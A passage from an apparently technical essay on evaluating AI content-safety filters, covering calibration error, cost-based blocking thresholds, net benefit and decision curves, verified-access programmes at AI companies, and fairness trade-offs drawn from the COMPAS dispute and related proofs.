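OLMo has the lowest overall ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it misses 54% of harmful items. Llama is almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items because it flags nearly everything, including 85% of the harmless ones. On general users' traffic, ECE would be close to the values in the last column if their harmless requests resembled the benchmark's. Gemma would then do worse than Qwen, although it does better on the balanced set.

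A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every score by one number, T. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a T of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62, but no verdict changes because scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5.

Hu concludes that a developer can obtain calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on held-out data. That is too optimistic if the held-out data are balanced and the traffic isn't. Temperature scaling changes the slope but not the intercept, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, even though among general users it should correspond to a 0.05% chance of harm. The developer also has to correct for the base rate.

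Liu and colleagues found another method, contextual calibration, more effective for prompts. It uses an input with no content to estimate the model's bias towards one verdict, then removes that bias. This shifts the intercept and needs no labelled data, but it corrects only the model's bias and does not account for a group's prevalence.

Calibration varies a good deal among newer guards. In tests by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard ranked requests slightly better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

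The same paper found that a guard that reasons before answering put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, a more extreme loss than the one Chegini and colleagues measured. Base-rate correction doesn't help either, because a score of exactly 1 has infinite odds and stays at 1 whatever the prevalence.

### Toxicity scores for comments about different groups

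None of these guard studies compares calibration between groups of people. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compares it between comments that mention different identities. To detect toxic comments, Surana trained a small language model in three ways: ordinary training, training that gives rare groups more weight, and Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst.

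| ECE | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| No identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Extra ECE, white people mentioned | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Extra ECE, Black people mentioned | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Extra ECE, women mentioned | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

With ordinary training, the overall expected calibration error (ECE) looks excellent because 18,217 of the 20,000 test comments mention no identity. In all eight identity groups, the ECE is 0.029 to 0.134 higher than it is for those comments.

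Some of that excess is probably noise, because the groups contained only 83 to 566 comments. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier scored 500 comments, with 350 in the lowest of 15 bands and the rest spread evenly over the others. Its ECE would be about 0.03 by chance, not far below the 0.039 measured for comments mentioning women. Resampling a small group doesn't remove this upward bias, so noise could explain some of the excess even though Surana's confidence intervals exclude zero.

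The effect of reweighting is harder to dismiss, because it tripled the excess for comments mentioning white people, and the excess was measured on the same 276 comments before and after. Group DRO nearly equalised calibration across groups, but only by making it poor for everyone, so a small gap between groups is not enough to show that a filter's scores are trustworthy. Temperature scaling didn't help any of the three models, since the best T was 1.0 each time.

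Calibration also affects how well human review catches a classifier's errors. When Surana sent the 30% of comments with the least confident verdicts to reviewers, the ordinary model's error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Its excess error on comments mentioning women fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. For comments mentioning white people, it fell only from 19.9 points to 11.4, because the model was confident in many of its wrong verdicts, so they never reached a reviewer. With Group DRO, deferring the least confident verdicts raised the error rate on the rest.

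The two fairness methods, reweighting and Group DRO, also created a risk for automatic removal. Surana looked at harmless comments mentioning white people, Muslims, or gay and lesbian people. The ordinary model scored none of them above 0.99, but the reweighted model scored 2.5% to 4.3% of them that high, depending on the group, and Group DRO 1.5% to 3.3%. A rule that removed everything above 0.99 would delete these high-scoring harmless comments without anyone reading them.

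## Setting thresholds by the cost of each kind of error

A calibrated score gives the probability that a request is harmful, but an operator still has to decide how high that probability must be to justify a block. That depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a wrongful block, meaning a false positive that the filter acts on. Suppose a miss is as bad as w wrongful blocks. For a request with a probability p of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of p × w and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p, both counted in wrongful blocks. The two costs are equal when p is:

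threshold probability = 1 / (1 + w)

Blocking a request is better than allowing it when the probability that it is harmful is above a threshold. This threshold probability is 10% if a miss is as bad as nine wrongful blocks, and 1% if it is as bad as 99. Prevalence doesn't change the threshold probability, but it affects how many requests reach it.

A limit of ten biopsies per cancer found, as in the F1 example, allows nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer, so it treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, point out that a doctor might use a lower threshold for a patient with young children who fears missing a cancer, and a higher one for an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures.

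The cost of each error also depends on the intervention. In one of their examples, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, so it is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Similarly, if a block prevents only half the harm because some people find the same information elsewhere, a w of 99 becomes 49.5 and the threshold probability rises from 1% to about 2%. Rerouting a request to a weaker model inconveniences a harmless user less than refusing it, which lowers the threshold.

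### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit applies the same exchange rate to all of a filter's decisions. For N requests:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) / w

The medical literature writes 1/w as the odds at the threshold probability, which is the same number. The unit is true positives, so a net benefit of 289 per million requests is as good as catching 289 harmful requests with no wrongful blocks. These are the results per million requests in the running example if a miss is as bad as nine wrongful blocks:

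| Option | General users | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Filter X | 289 | 39,894 |
| Filter Y | −636 | 46,444 |
| Block everything | −110,556 | −55,556 |

Filter Y is the best option for specialists, but for general users it is worse than having no filter.

A decision curve, introduced by Vickers and Elkin in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It always includes a line for intervening on nobody, which stays at zero, and one for intervening on everybody, which falls to zero where the threshold probability equals the prevalence. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with invented data on men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, 10% of whom have an aggressive form. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying all of them has a net benefit of zero. A second test with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a net benefit of 3 true positives per 100 men.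 A prediction model has a higher net benefit, and using it is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers.

The model is the best option at most thresholds up to 20%, the highest that Vickers and colleagues consider reasonable. Below 2% or 3%, biopsying everyone is slightly better.

Leaving out the "block everything" line can make a bad filter look good. Suppose a miss among specialists is as bad as 99 wrongful blocks. Filter X then has a net benefit of 39,990 per million requests, which is lower than the 40,404 from blocking everything. X spares specialists about 949,000 wrongful blocks, but it also misses 10,000 harmful requests, which are as bad as 990,000 wrongful blocks. A product that blocks everything is useless, so in practice this result would be a reason to use Y or to close the product to that group.

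### Break-even costs for filters X and Y

An operator who can't name an exact value for w can still work out where the best choice changes. The break-even point between two filters is:

break-even w = (difference in false positive rate / difference in sensitivity) × odds against harm

For X and Y, the fraction is 0.06, which gives the earlier figures of about 120 for general users and 1.1 for specialists. The same formula gives the other boundaries, since blocking nothing makes both sensitivity and the false positive rate 0, and blocking everything makes them both 1.

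| Best option | Wrongful blocks as bad as one miss, general users | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | below 2.5 | below 0.02 |
| Filter X | 2.5 to 120 | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| Filter Y | 120 to about 39,600 | 1.1 to 376 |
| Block everything | above 39,600 | above 376 |

Two people who disagree about exactly how bad a miss is may still agree on which filter to use. If one thinks a miss is as bad as 10 wrongful blocks and the other thinks it is as bad as 100, both should choose X for general users and Y for specialists.

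These calculations require the prevalence in the group, not in the test set. If half the test set is harmful and a miss is as bad as nine wrongful blocks, the raw counts give Y a higher net benefit than X (0.474 per request against 0.400), even though X is better for general users. The same problem arises in medical case-control studies, where researchers choose how many ill and healthy people to include. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts decision curves to such studies. For a filter, the developer can measure sensitivity and the false positive rate on the test set and combine them with the group's prevalence.

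Running a filter has drawbacks even when it makes no mistakes. To account for them, Vickers and colleagues ask for the most patients a doctor would test with a perfect test to find one case, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from net benefit. If an operator would run a perfect filter on at most 10,000 requests to catch one harmful request, the deduction is 100 per million. When w is nine, this removes a third of X's net benefit among general users and almost none of it among specialists.

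Vickers and colleagues also argue that the option with the highest expected benefit is the rational choice even if its lead isn't statistically significant. Someone hurrying home, for example, should take the bus route that has been faster on average, because they have to take one of the two. This makes sense when choosing between two filters that are equally easy to install. Confidence intervals are still useful for deciding whether to gather more data first, since with rare harm the lead may depend on a handful of labelled requests.

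### Why its size can't be compared between groups

The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, because a perfect filter catches every harmful request and blocks nothing else. That is 500 per million for general users and 50,000 per million for specialists. With w at nine, filter X's net benefit is 138 times as high among specialists, although its error rates are the same in both groups. X therefore prevents more harm per request among specialists, which could help an operator decide where to install it first, but the comparison doesn't show that X works better for them.

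Dividing net benefit by prevalence gives a perfect filter a score of 1 in any group:

rescaled net benefit = sensitivity − false positive rate × odds against harm / w

Some medical papers plot this version, including *A multicenter, clinically interpretable prediction model for malignancy risk*, which is about thyroid nodules. It still depends on prevalence, through the odds against harm. Another rescaled score, weighted accuracy, counts each harmless request that the filter lets through as 1/w of a catch, then divides the total by what a perfect filter would get. Flores and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier gets a score of 1 on this too, whatever the prevalence. With w at nine, the two scores disagree about which group filter X serves better:

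| Score for filter X | General users | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit per million | 289 | 39,894 |
| Rescaled net benefit | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Weighted accuracy | 0.998 | 0.935 |

The two scores have the same maximum, but rescaled net benefit is zero for a filter that blocks nothing, while weighted accuracy is zero for one that gets every decision wrong. Blocking nothing has a weighted accuracy of 0.996 among general users, so X's 0.998 is only a slight improvement. A high rescaled net benefit can be similarly misleading when harm is common. With w at 99, X scores 0.80 among specialists, but blocking everything scores 0.81.

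Dividing net benefit by a group's prevalence doesn't change which filter ranks first within that group, so an operator can use either version to choose a filter.

### One set of costs, two score thresholds

An operator who puts the same costs on errors in both groups will usually need a different score threshold for each. Take a score calibrated on a half-harmful test set, and assume that the base-rate correction holds for both groups. The score s at which blocking becomes worthwhile is then given by:

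s / (1 − s) = odds against harm / w

| Wrongful blocks as bad as one miss | Threshold probability | Score threshold, general users | Score threshold, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.9995 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.996 | 0.68 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.02 |

With w at 99, the operator should block general users' requests that score above 0.95 and specialists' requests that score above 0.16. It should therefore block a request that scores 0.5 if it comes from a specialist, but not if it comes from a general user. Flores and colleagues do the equivalent calculation by first correcting each score for the base rate, then applying one threshold probability to everyone.

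Using one score threshold for both groups also implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. A threshold of 0.95 for everyone implies that a miss is as bad as 105 wrongful blocks among general users but no worse than one among specialists, and few operators would choose those values deliberately.

The costs themselves may differ between groups. If a wrongful block does ten times as much damage to a specialist, because it interrupts paid work, then w falls from 99 to 9.9 and the specialists' score threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.66. (Whether it is fair to give groups different thresholds is a separate question.)

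For this purpose, a score needs to be accurate only near the threshold. Flores and colleagues note that a classifier that is badly calibrated elsewhere can still support the best decisions, provided that requests scoring above the threshold have a higher probability of harm than the threshold probability, and those scoring below it have a lower one. With w at 99, the blocking decision for a general user's request that scores 0.999 is the same whether its chance of being harmful is 33% or 20%.

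Net benefit can also help when one model ranks cases better and another is better calibrated. In an example from *Decision curve analysis* (2023), the Sunnybrook model for predicting prostate cancer had a higher AUC than the PCPT model (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither fact shows which model leads to better decisions. Net benefit can, because it counts the errors each model makes at the threshold, whatever their cause.

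### When the costs or the base rate are uncertain

If the plausible costs fall on both sides of a break-even point, an operator can average over them. Flores and colleagues do this in their paper on binary classification by setting the cost of a wrongful block at c and the cost of a miss at 1 − c, so that c is also the threshold probability. The ordinary Brier score is twice the expected cost averaged over every c from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a miss is at least nine times as bad as a wrongful block would reject every c above 0.1, or 90% of that range.

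This was the objection that Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers raised in 2017. They argued that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no doctor would use, and that net benefit at a few realistic thresholds (such as 5%, 10% and 20%) better reflects clinical priorities. Flores and colleagues accept the objection but keep the score, limiting the average to a plausible range from a to b:

1. Raise every score below a to a, and lower every score above b to b.
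2. Calculate the Brier score from these limited scores.
3. Subtract the Brier score that perfect predictions would get under the same limits.
4. Divide by 2(b − a) to get the average cost per request.

(The published formula leaves out the 2, which doubles every value but doesn't affect rankings.)

Suppose an operator thinks a miss is as bad as somewhere between 9 and 99 wrongful blocks, which puts the threshold between 1% and 10%. One harmless request scores 0.95 and another scores 0.15. The ordinary Brier score gives the first request 40 times the penalty of the second, but any threshold in the range would wrongly block both. The limited version lowers both scores to 0.10 and gives them the same penalty. A harmless request that scores 0.05 gets about a quarter of that penalty, because only the lower thresholds would wrongly block it.

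When Flores and colleagues reproduced the analysis by Assel and colleagues, the limited Brier score ranked tests in much the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold. The rankings differed only where net benefit varied substantially between thresholds, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A limited score is convenient for choosing among many models because it gives one number, while a decision curve shows where the ranking changes, which matters more when only a few filters are under consideration.

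Averaging also requires an easily overlooked judgement about how to weight the possible costs. Suppose w could be anywhere from 9 to 999. A Brier score limited to the matching thresholds, 0.1% to 10%, counts each miss as about 19 wrongful blocks, because most of that range lies nearer to 10%. The limited log loss, also proposed by Flores and colleagues, spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold and counts each miss as about 44. Both values are below the break-even point of 120, so both measures favour filter X for general users. But someone who keeps the cost of a wrongful block fixed and considers every w from 9 to 999 equally likely would count each miss as 504 and choose Y. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of their average depends on assumptions about which costs stay fixed. An operator with a range this wide should state the break-even point and argue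 about whether the true w is above it.

Uncertainty about prevalence has a similar effect. If general users' prevalence could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1%, the break-even point between X and Y falls from about 600 to 60 across that range. If the filter's threshold stays fixed, expected cost is linear in prevalence, so using the average of the plausible values gives the right choice. If the operator plans to adjust the threshold as prevalence changes, the average is not enough. The other paper by Flores and colleagues handles this case with a version of log loss that corrects the scores for each prevalence in a range and averages the resulting costs.

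### Catastrophic harms and people who adapt

The harm from a rare catastrophe is the hardest to estimate. Suppose 1 biology request in 100,000 would help someone build a weapon, and experts' estimates of w, the number of wrongful blocks that would be as bad as one miss, range from a thousand to ten million. On a score calibrated on a half-harmful test set, the best threshold could then be anywhere from 0.99 to 0.01, which is too wide a range for the method to choose a threshold. An operator who skips the calculation still makes a judgement about w, because any threshold implies a value for it. With no classifier, blocking every biology request is better than blocking none if w is above about 100,000.

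Anthropic made this kind of choice when it blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch. It compared blocking them with holding back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The analysis should include that option too, because a block that is far too strict compared with a better filter can still be preferable to a delay, which would deny the model to everyone.

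A single w also hides differences in severity. Filter Y catches 75 more harmful requests than X per million requests from general users, but the value of those extra catches depends heavily on whether they are crude insults or serious attempts to build malware. If a filter scores each category of harm separately, the operator can set a threshold for each. Otherwise, the operator can weight each catch in proportion to its severity.

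Net benefit scores each request separately, which is wrong when attackers keep trying. Suppose the 500 harmful requests in a million come from 100 people who each make five attempts at a goal and need only one attempt to succeed. If errors are independent, X blocks all five attempts for 33 of these people and Y does so for 77. Y then wrongly blocks about 200 more requests than X for each extra person it stops, compared with 120 for each extra harmful request it catches. If the same 500 requests came from ten people who made 50 attempts each, even Y would probably stop at most one of them.

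Attackers also look for whatever the filter misses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on known kinds of attack, but people who search for the requests it still answers will succeed more than 8.5% of the time. The sensitivity in a net benefit calculation should therefore come from recent attacks by people trying to beat the filter, and even that figure will go out of date.

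The filter can also change prevalence. Suppose a strict filter drives away four fifths of the people making harmful requests, and prevalence among general users falls from 0.05% to 0.01%. With w at 99, the formula would then raise the score threshold from 0.95 to 0.99. But the filter caused the fall in prevalence, so raising the threshold could bring those people back. The operator should instead compare each filter at the prevalence it would produce. If Y deterred half of all harmful requests and X deterred none, there would be about 12 misses per million with Y and 100 with X, and the break-even point would fall from 120 to about 103. A filter can also raise prevalence, because blocked users may resend harmful requests and frustrated harmless users may leave.

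### Separate thresholds for verified users

AI companies already use different operating points for different groups by relaxing safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. In May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some manually vetted users from its classifiers. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that Mythos is available only to vetted organisations, while Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

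For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access) since October 2026. Individuals can get only Defense, and Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. It considers the applicant's work, identity and customers, and the risk that someone else could gain access to the capabilities. The programme requires data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access later. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an earlier version of the programme, under which users could not apply to unblock prohibited uses such as writing ransomware.

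OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who complete further verification, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers named Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Approval depends on identity, risk and intended use. Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those without one return to standard access. The requirement makes sense because accounts with weaker safeguards are attractive to thieves. OpenAI also has a programme for selected life science institutions, and acknowledges in *Life Science Research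 Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Verification can justify looser safeguards in two ways. Professionals lose more from a wrongful block, which lowers w in the threshold formula, and checks on who they are should make harmful intent rarer. The second effect is particularly important when the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose. Suppose that, among specialists' requests that look like attacks, 98% are authorised work and 2% come from people who intend harm. If the text of the two kinds is indistinguishable, neither a different threshold nor a better text classifier can separate them. Blocking such requests is then worthwhile only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a wrongful block. If verification keeps out nine tenths of the people who intend harm, that figure rises to about 490.

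OpenAI also moves the threshold in the other direction. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A higher base rate justifies a stricter threshold, but only if the assessment is accurate. If it relied on a single earlier flag from filter Y, for instance, more than 95% of the flagged general users would have been flagged by mistake, and stricter treatment would expose them to more false alarms. Anthropic's usage policy acknowledges that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

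Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better filter can reduce both. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, which would be an improvement at any value of w. But OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

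Neither company appears to have published a miss rate or a false positive rate for any verified tier, so outsiders can't calculate the net benefit of these programmes. One of the few clues to how much the standard safeguards reduce performance comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, on which Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small on this mix of tasks, but it could be far larger for a virologist whose work is mostly dual-use.

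## Choosing between fairness criteria that cannot all be met

An operator whose filter treats two groups differently will have to say whether that is fair. It could check whether the filter's error rates are the same in both groups, or whether flagged content is equally likely to be harmful in both. When the prevalence of harm differs between the groups, a filter that catches some harmful content but also flags some harmless content cannot pass both checks.

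The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct. Researchers had much the same argument about educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, as Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

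### What equal precision does to false positive rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the COMPAS dispute with an identity that follows from the definitions. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), so:

FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision

In N requests with prevalence π, FP is N(1 − π) × false positive rate, and TP is Nπ × sensitivity. Substituting these and dividing by N(1 − π) gives:

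false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

The first factor is the odds of harm, which are 105 times as high among specialists as among general users. If a filter has the same precision and sensitivity in both groups, its false positive rate must also be 105 times as high among specialists. Suppose sensitivity and precision are both 80% in each group. The last two factors then multiply to 0.2, so the false positive rate must be 0.2/1,999 (0.01%) for general users and 0.2/19 (1.05%) for specialists. If errors are independent, a general user who sends 100 harmless requests has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, while a specialist has a 65% chance.

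In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and sensitivity were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because sensitivity was also higher for black defendants.

Chouldechova also calculates how such a gap affects people who have done nothing wrong. If a flag brings a penalty, the average penalty for harmless members of two groups differs by the penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With the rates above and a 24-hour suspension for every flag, a specialist would be suspended for an average of 15 minutes per harmless request, and a general user for about 9 seconds.

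### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Harmful cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. A short proof shows why. Write h for the average score of harmful requests and l for that of harmless ones, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence:

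π = πh + (1 − π)l

Rearranging gives:

1 − h = l × (1 − π)/π

The left side is the same for both groups, but the odds against harm on the right are 1,999 for general users and 19 for specialists. The equation can hold for both only if l is 0 and h is 1, which means perfect prediction.

Filter X has the same error rates for general users and specialists, so its scores can't be calibrated in both groups and also have equal averages across the groups for harmless requests and for harmful ones. If it gives every flag and every pass a score calibrated for the user's group, harmless requests have an average score of 0.04% among general users and 1.1% among specialists. Harmful requests have an average score of 23% among general users and 78% among specialists.

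Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. They measure closeness as the difference between two rates, which can mislead when harm is rare. Prevalences of 0.05% and 5% are only about five percentage points apart, and the false positive rates of 0.01% and 1.05% are about one point apart. But a one-point difference in false positive rates means about 10,000 more false alarms per million requests.

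Smola and Smola add a third kind of criterion, which requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups and so makes their flag rates equal. They prove that when base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one satisfies any two of the three kinds. Equal flag rates are the easiest to reject for a filter, because a filter that flagged specialists only as often as general users would miss nearly all of the specialists' harmful requests. Their main theorem is that whenever the two groups' data differ, a classifier can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, so no such list can certify fairness.

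All these results assume that prevalence is fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to how a classifier treats them. Equal error rates and equal precision can then sometimes both hold, because different penalties can make the groups' prevalences equal. For example, an operator might suspend specialists after one harmful request and general users only after five. The operator would then have to justify unequal penalties instead of unequal errors.

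### Equal error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds, the criterion that a classifier should have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. Their weaker criterion, equal opportunity, covers only people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For a filter, these are the people who send harmless requests, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

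The case for requiring equal rates depends on who should bear the burden when a classifier can't tell two people apart. A harmless specialist can face extra blocks because other specialists send harmful requests that look similar. Requiring equal rates shifts this burden to the operator, who, unlike the specialist, can collect better data or build a better filter.

Equalising false positive rates can leave both groups worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, suppose that society wants to detain defendants whose risk of violent reoffending is above 25%. In the COMPAS data, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to raise the threshold to 31% for black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The published sentence swaps these two numbers, which contradicts the rest of the passage.) Courts would then detain some white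 defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some black defendants whose risk is above it. If most violent crime happens within communities, other black people would suffer most of the harm from those releases.

Equal false positive rates don't prove that a classifier is good. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the predictions for black defendants progressively worse by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

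### One risk threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. A filter would then block any request above a set probability of harm, whoever sent it. Under any other rule, it would sometimes block a request while letting through a riskier one from the other group.

Error rates will usually differ between populations under this rule, because of what economists call infra-marginality. The threshold determines how borderline requests are treated, but error rates and precision are averages that include many requests far from the threshold. Suppose there are four kinds of requests, and the chance that a request of a given kind is harmful doesn't depend on who sends it. The filter blocks any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

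| Kind of request | Chance of harm | Per million, general users | Per million, specialists | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0% | 997,400 | 780,000 | Pass |
| Doubtful | 5% | 2,000 | 100,000 | Pass |
| Suspicious | 20% | 200 | 90,000 | Block |
| Blatant | 90% | 400 | 30,000 | Block |

Prevalence is the usual 0.05% for general users and 5% for specialists. The false positive rate is 0.02% for general users and 7.9% for specialists, and sensitivity is 80% and 90%, respectively. Precision is 67% for general users but 38% for specialists, because most of the blocks on specialists are for suspicious requests. The filter applies the same standard to everyone, so every gap comes from the different mix of risks in each group.

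The operator could also bring the false positive rates close together, to 0.21% and 0.32%, by blocking general users' doubtful requests and letting specialists' suspicious ones through. But it would wrongly block 19 requests from general users for each extra harmful one it caught, and would avoid only four wrongful blocks for each extra harmful request it missed from specialists. If a miss is as bad as nine wrongful blocks, both changes do more harm than good.

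Two populations with the same prevalence can still have different error rates under one threshold. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example in which the error rates differ because the two populations' risks have the same average but different distributions.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument is strongest when the decisions both help and harm the same community, as they think is often true of violent crime. The argument is weaker for a malware filter, because most of the people the filter protects are outside the community of specialists whose work it interrupts.

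A single threshold can also be unfair if the scores it is applied to are flawed. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to discriminate against black applicants, so it estimates risk from postcodes alone. The scores can be calibrated for both races even though the bank uses them to deny loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas. Similarly, a filter that gave every specialist request about malware the same score could be calibrated while ignoring details that would show many of them to be harmless. Calibration for specialists overall also doesn't ensure calibration for smaller groups, such as specialists who write in Vietnamese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes this kind of objection to the philosopher Lily Hu.

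In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that fairness may require calibration between groups in one case and not in another. If they are right, we can't settle what a filter should do from the COMPAS example.

### Equal precision

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that equal predictive values are the only formal test of whether a procedure is fair. This criterion is attractive for a filter because it makes a flag equally strong evidence against anyone who receives one. That matters most when flags have consequences of their own, such as an investigation or a suspended account.

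But an operator can equalise precision by making a filter worse. Filter X's precision is 29% for general users and 98% for specialists. It would be 29% for both if X flagged about 100,000 harmless requests per million from specialists instead of 950, which would benefit nobody.

A single risk threshold doesn't generally produce equal precision across groups, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated in each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves equal precision, but it needs separate rules for each group and sometimes treats requests with the same score differently at random. Its criterion also requires passed requests to be equally likely to be harmful in both groups, which is very demanding when prevalence differs a hundredfold. If a filter is informative, the requests it passes are harmful less often than the group's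 traffic as a whole, so the shared rate would have to be below 0.05%, the prevalence among general users. To reach that rate among specialists, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of harmful requests.

Comparing precision is a poor test for bias in human decisions too. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates between groups can be misleading.

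Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, looks at a different ratio, the number of false positives per false negative. Hellman treats a difference in this ratio between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfairness in itself. When prevalence differs this much, that suspicion will often be wrong. Filter X has the same error rates for both groups, but it produces about ten false positives for every false negative among general users and about one for every ten false negatives among specialists.

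### Least total harm

An operator could instead choose the thresholds that do the least total harm, weighting each kind of error by how harmful it is. If each kind of error is equally harmful no matter whom it affects, the result is again a single risk threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept exceptions where the harm from an error differs between groups, or where a decision affects people other than the one being judged. This approach is appealing because it counts everyone affected, including victims who never use the system.

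A criterion based on total harm does not account for who bears it, so a small gain for each member of a large group can outweigh a serious loss for a small group. Hinsch addresses this separately from procedural fairness by also requiring that the burdens on individuals be proportionate.

The most defensible approach for a safety filter is probably to minimise total harm while capping the false positive rate in every group. The cap would let some harmful requests through, but it would limit how often the filter blocks harmless specialists because of what other specialists do. Unlike a requirement for equal false positive rates, it wouldn't give the operator a reason to block more general users just to close a gap. Equal precision is better treated as a concern for reviewers, who need to know how far to trust a flag.

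### Groups that are the targets of harm

A group can be harmed by misses as well as by false alarms. Hate speech in a language mostly reaches people who read that language, so a filter that rarely flags such speech may look lenient towards the language's speakers while leaving them unprotected.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote it to condemn it, and hateful sentences without slurs or profanity. These are some of the results for two of the systems, a small version of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard-Qwen:

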